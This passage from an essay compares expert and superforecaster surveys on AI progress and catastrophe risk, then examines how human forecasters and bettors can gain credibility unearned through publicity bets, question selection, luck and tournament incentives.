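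The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm, so superforecasters didn't necessarily become more frightened. Nearly 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The next wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered harm directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62%, and the public 35%.

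Superforecasters were the more worried group here, but this doesn't reverse the XPT's result. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 16 million times as many deaths as this question requires. Panellists were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and someone can expect many such events while thinking that people will learn from each one.

FRI also asked LEAP's experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the XPT's definition of a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even the 10% is below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT without assuming rapid progress. Experts may have become less worried since 2022,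 but the difference could equally be because LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers.

The fivefold increase between the two scenarios may be consistent with the 2023 collaboration, even though news about AI's abilities hardly changed anyone's estimate there. Each question in the collaboration covered one development, while LEAP's rapid scenario combines many advances in a few years. Several advances together could matter far more than any one of them, and Rosenberg and colleagues never asked how participants would react to several at once.

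FRI's announcement gives the catastrophe figures for experts only, so it can't show whether the XPT's gap on this question has closed. The superforecasters' figures would have been especially useful, because the 2023 sceptics had said they would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds. FRI said its next wave would cover the benefits of AI.

Other recent surveys can't supply the missing evidence because they use different thresholds for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. That is far higher than the LEAP experts' 0.08% to 1% by 2030. *New paper*, a post introducing the MIT study, explains that a catastrophe there means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar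 scale, so a single cyberattack would qualify if its losses were large enough.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's early forecasts of AI progress proved too low, often within months. The clearest case is a question about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important open problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, collected by 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

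On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, as Zvi reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The forecast of 60% by 2040 was reasonable, since it put the event above even odds, and its Brier score is 0.16, where 1 is the worst possible. The 10% forecast for 2027 underestimated the speed of progress and scores 0.81.

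Murphy and colleagues describe why panellists disagreed. Many with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. One with a low forecast cited the institute's president, who had said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. It is usually wise to discount a company's claims about its own product, but Hassabis was wrong by only about two months. The company that succeeded, however, was a rival of Google DeepMind.

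Coding progressed even faster than the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. So the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest, but the 2030 forecast was still far too low.

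In April and May 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months left in the year, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of both forecasts.

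These misses don't favour either group much, because the two had made similar forecasts. Like the milestone bets, they also come from questions that can resolve early only if AI progresses quickly. But they weaken the reassurance some people took from LEAP's first results, when Murphy and colleagues stressed that the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

A strictly worded question can also stay open after a very similar event. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. FRI did not count the order, because Anthropic had already released the models.

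AI may also have caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now match them on the institute's forecasting test. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing human forecasts from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because its reputation depends on superforecasters.

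### Several gaps instead of one

The difference between the groups depends heavily on how terrible an outcome they are asked about and how soon it has to happen.

| Study | Outcome | Sceptics or superforecasters | Concerned participants or experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Collaboration, 2023 | AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
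| Collaboration, 2023 | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 0.9 |

Concerned people did not give clearly higher estimates in every row, so they are not simply gloomier about everything. The disagreement is about whether AI will do something close to irreversible this century. The evidence from 2023 shows no real convergence on that question, and FRI's 2026 announcement compares only the experts' answers with each other.

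The disagreement about when AI will become powerful was smaller to begin with, and by 2026 it had almost gone. Most of the change came from superforecasters, which fits their record of underestimating AI by more. But people can agree about the timing and still disagree about the danger. The sceptics of 2023 already expected AI to outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, yet they put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

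Comparing medians also hides how much people within each group disagree. In LEAP, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Profession explains little of this disagreement. FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers two groups at a time, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20.

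## How these markers can be acquired without being earned

People trust forecasters who have won bets or placed well in tournaments, so even a poor forecaster can benefit from such a record. Those who fear AI and those who dismiss the danger can gain this credibility without earning it, in much the same ways.

### Paying for attention

In March 2023 a pseudonymous Twitter user, James Medlock, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. He told Quartz it was a joke, because $1 million would be worth very little if he lost. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted on different terms, betting $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $27,000, that bitcoin's price would reach $1 million within 90 days.

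The economics blogger Noah Smith pointed out in *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars* that Srinivasan would make less by winning the bet than by buying bitcoin. He could have bought 37 bitcoins with his $1 million stake, and they would be worth $37 million if his prediction came true. Winning the bet would return his stake and give him one bitcoin worth $1 million.

Compared with buying bitcoin, the bet would cost a true believer $35 million, while someone who expected the price to stay flat would lose only the $1 million. Spence's condition requires a signal to cost the sincere person less than the pretender, but this bet would cost the sincere person more. It made financial sense only for a believer who already owned as much bitcoin as he wanted and would otherwise have kept the money in cash.

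Srinivasan conceded on 2 May, about halfway through the 90 days, with bitcoin at about $28,700 according to Unchained. The Block reported that he paid Medlock $500,000 and split another $1 million between the charity GiveDirectly and a bitcoin research centre. He described the money as the price of "a provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy. A critic in Flux accused him of pretending, after losing, that this had been his plan all along. The accusation is partly unfair, because Smith had reported the same aim when the bet began.

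The signal was costly, but anyone who valued the attention at more than $1.5 million could have sent it, whatever they believed about the dollar. An investor with $150 million in bitcoin, for example, would recover the whole sum if the publicity raised the price by 1%. Greg Colbourn's prepaid bet with Vasco Grilo has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because Colbourn also wanted publicity.

### Weak opponents and easy questions

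Medlock's win is not evidence that he forecasts well. The bet favored him as long as the chance of bitcoin rising 37-fold in three months was below 50%, and almost nobody thought it was higher. Someone who bet only against opponents like Srinivasan could build a perfect record without any unusual knowledge.

People can do much the same on forecasting platforms by choosing their questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Suppose two people know the true probabilities of 100 events, half at 5% and half at 40%. If one forecasts every event and the other forecasts only the 5% events, their expected average scores are 0.144 and 0.048. Lower scores are better, so the second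 person looks three times as good despite having the same knowledge.

Platforms can instead compare each person's score with the crowd's, but a forecaster could then enter bad forecasts from puppet accounts to make the crowd easier to beat. Relative scores also give people little reason to correct small probabilities, which matter most in forecasts of catastrophe. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who knows an event is impossible, when the crowd gives it 5%, improves their relative score by only 0.00125. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering would lower their average.

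People can climb the rankings by copying others' forecasts on platforms that reward answering many questions. Lawsen, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer who always entered the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within a few months.

### Unbroken records by luck

If 1,000 people each make ten bets on coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them wins all ten. Among 10,000 people, about ten will.

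Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 bettors are skilled and win 70% of their even-money bets. About three of them will win ten in a row, as will about ten of the other 9,900. That makes 12 or 13 perfect records, fewer than a quarter of which belong to skilled bettors. The next ten bets would be more informative, because the skilled bettors can expect to win seven and the lucky ones only five. The Good Judgment Project did this kind of check when it followed its superforecasters into a second year.

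Luck can matter even more in a large tournament. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th by typical error, and the contestants with the smallest typical errors never won.

Aldous explains that the best contestants all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. Contestants of middling skill make larger errors, but there are many of them, and a few will happen to err towards what occurs. For example, if every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster gets a penalty of 25 on 100 questions. Someone who randomly answers 40% or 60% on each question gets 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

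This result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants an error of 15 points, accurate contestants still won more often than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than one might expect. His contestants' errors were also independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to make similar errors.

### Refusals, late deadlines and forgotten losses

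A challenger can look brave by offering terms that an honest opponent should refuse, then treating each refusal as an admission of doubt. Bryan Caplan's 2026 prepaid bet is worth accepting only for someone who puts the chance of extinction before 2030 above about 46%, so someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2100 has no reason to take it. Caplan's remark that almost nobody had sought such a bet in nine years is not evidence against people with lower estimates or later dates. A confident challenger can avoid this problem by letting the other side choose some of the terms, as Julian Simon did when he let Paul Ehrlich pick the metals and the date.

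Distant deadlines help people who want credit now and don't mind being wrong later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell who was asked whether the US government would sue a large technology company by January 2025. A forecast of "yes" could earn points soon, but a forecast of "no" would probably take five years to earn any, and by then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

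Some platforms have rewarded this by accident. They averaged a person's score over the days a question was open, so an early forecast counted for everything if the event happened early and for very little if it never happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. A forecaster who reports q for the first two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected penalty of

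0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

which is lowest when q is 74%. The platform rewards someone who believes 10% for saying 74%. Sempere and Lawsen found forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office that started too high, as this incentive would predict, though they doubt that anyone did it deliberately.

Forecasters who leave the date out of a prediction, as Ehrlich did after losing his bet to Simon, can always say it has yet to come true. AI sceptics can protect themselves similarly by raising the standard for real intelligence each time an AI meets the old one.

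Losses also tend to get less attention than wins. If someone makes 20 bets on coin tosses and announces only the wins, their followers will see a record of about ten out of ten. A record can also be skewed without any dishonesty by the bettor. Simon's win over Ehrlich, for instance, is much more famous than his loss on timber prices. The sceptics who publicly conceded their bets on AI milestones years early deserve credit for doing so.

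### Why a prize for the winner rewards exaggeration

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Their expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to 0.40, but their chance of the prize is six times as high. Reporting 61% would work just as well if the others stayed honest, but they have the same incentive to exaggerate, and any report below 100% could lose to a higher one.

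Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and found that they should typically push their reported probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a real case of strategic forecasting, in which the winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

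A title can distort forecasts in the same way as a cash prize. For example, people near the cutoff for the superforecaster title had a reason to gamble. But the incentive is usually modest. In simulations by Sempere and Lawsen, a perfect forecaster facing 30 rivals on only five questions could raise their chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3% by distorting two answers. With about ten questions, distorting any one answer helped much less.

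More questions don't always make honesty the best strategy. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a contestant far ahead of the rest should play safe. Suppose one contestant knows that each of many events has a 90% chance of happening, while the others know nothing about the events and report 50%. If the expert reports 90%, they lose when fewer than 70% of the events happen. If they report 70%, they lose only when fewer than 60% happen. The cautious report is less accurate but more likely to win. MacKay protected his lead in the York football contest in the same way. But Monroe and colleagues also found a case in which two contestants stay close to their true beliefs, because each has a real chance of winning and neither is sure what the other will report.

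### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty the strictly best strategy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n contestants, and a score of 1 minus the Brier score, each person's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

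In the example with ten forecasters, someone who reports 60% like everyone else still has a 10% chance of winning. Someone who exaggerates by reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.60 against the others' 0.76, which now lowers their chance to 8.4%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. Even a perfect forecaster facing nine people who are completely wrong would win only 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

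This version guarantees honesty only if contestants believe the questions' outcomes are independent. That assumption is reasonable for a mixture of elections and oil prices, but poor for AI, where a single improvement in language models can settle many questions at once. The first version still works in that case. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, commented on a forum post about these incentives that the company had tried lotteries and that they seemed "somewhat helpful".

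### Honest reasons to refuse a bet

Some people, including some of the churchgoers in the Judgment Day experiment, refuse to bet on religious grounds. Others object to the harm gambling does. Commenters on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, complained that the prediction market Kalshi had become a back door for sports betting across the United States. One cited a figure linking gambling to 4.2% of suicides in the Australian state of Victoria.

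Lack of money is an equally good reason to refuse a bet. MacKay explains Kelly betting, a rule that maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's money. Under this rule, someone who thinks they have a probability p of winning an even-money bet should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their money. A person who is 60% confident and has $2,000 should therefore stake $400. If a rich critic insists on $1,000, they should refuse, even though they would expect to gain $200, because someone who kept staking half their money on such bets would lose about 3% of it per bet in the long run.

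A person may also decline a bet because they expect others to misread a loss, which was a sound reason for Simon to turn down Ehrlich's second bet. People with moderate views may find nobody to bet with. One commenter under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* expected that on almost every issue, people with more extreme views on either side would rather bet with each other.

Someone who has any of these reasons for not betting can still publish a probability and a date, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for the Mathematical Olympiad without staking money. Listeners have much more reason to be suspicious of a person who won't bet and also won't say what they expect, or when, than of one who only declines to bet.

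### Does forecasting deserve its funding?

The post that prompted those complaints about gambling appeared in April 2026 and started a dispute over whether forecasting has earned its reputation. A former number-one forecaster on Manifold wrote it, despite having something to lose by arguing that the skill was overrated. The forecaster estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with no tangible gains comparable to freeing hens from cages or saving people from malaria. The forecaster argued that forecasting continued to attract money because it had become part of the movement's culture and because it is a game that feels like useful work.

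Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, declared his interest and conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been far from what he had dreamed of. He was also "underwhelmed" by how well both experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's abilities. But he said FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, mostly in ways it could not make public.

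Outsiders can't check those confidential examples, and bets and scored forecasts are meant to replace claims of that kind. Rosenberg's public example is better evidence. XPT participants expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreement about AI's impact did not depend on those results. Rosenberg said these findings had partly inspired the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks. He thought it fairer to compare FRI with think tanks and with research groups such as Our World in Data than with charities whose results are easy to count.

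Other replies disputed the sums. The post had listed the Swift Centre among groups that received millions. The Centre replied that most of its income came from clients, and the critic accepted the correction. One commenter estimated that perhaps $10 million a year of the money meant for AI and the long-term future was spent on forecasting. Another reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025 and had recently closed. The critic welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to give at least $5 million a year to forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

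A superforecaster at the charity adviser Founders Pledge offered a different defence. People at institutions that use forecasting had told him that they mainly valued having to ask precise questions and bring disagreements into the open, and that the numbers were almost a side effect. He knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

Accurate forecasts can be useless, and a tournament can make an organisation look rigorous without improving any decision, as the critic says. But the critic's phrase "no tangible gains" is too strong, because the XPT and its successors showed that people can largely agree about the pace of AI while disagreeing enormously about its danger, which is useful to anyone deciding which research to fund. It is still unclear whether that was worth the money. One researcher in the discussion was planning a randomised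 trial of whether forecasts change decisions, which would be better evidence than either side offered.

### What a reader can check

Before giving someone credit for a bet, readers can check whether both sides agreed in advance on the date, the odds and how to handle doubtful cases. They can also check whether the stake was large for that bettor, since $1,000 may be a month's rent to one person and trivial to another, and whether it was large compared with the attention the bet attracted.

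A win means much more when it is shown alongside all the person's other bets, with the odds, the losses and the bets still open. The equivalent for a tournament is the rules for awarding prizes and a list of every question, including those the forecaster skipped.

The judge of a bet should have nothing to gain from its outcome. Caplan judges his own bet with Holden Karnofsky, for instance, so readers have to rely on his reputation. A published price or official statistic can settle a bet instead if the bettors trust whoever compiles it.

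These checks can still miss a bad signal. Srinivasan and Medlock fixed their terms in advance, staked a sum that would ruin most people, and let the market price decide the winner. But anyone who really expected bitcoin to reach $1 million should have bought bitcoin instead. To notice this, a reader also had to consider what else a sincere person would have done with the money.
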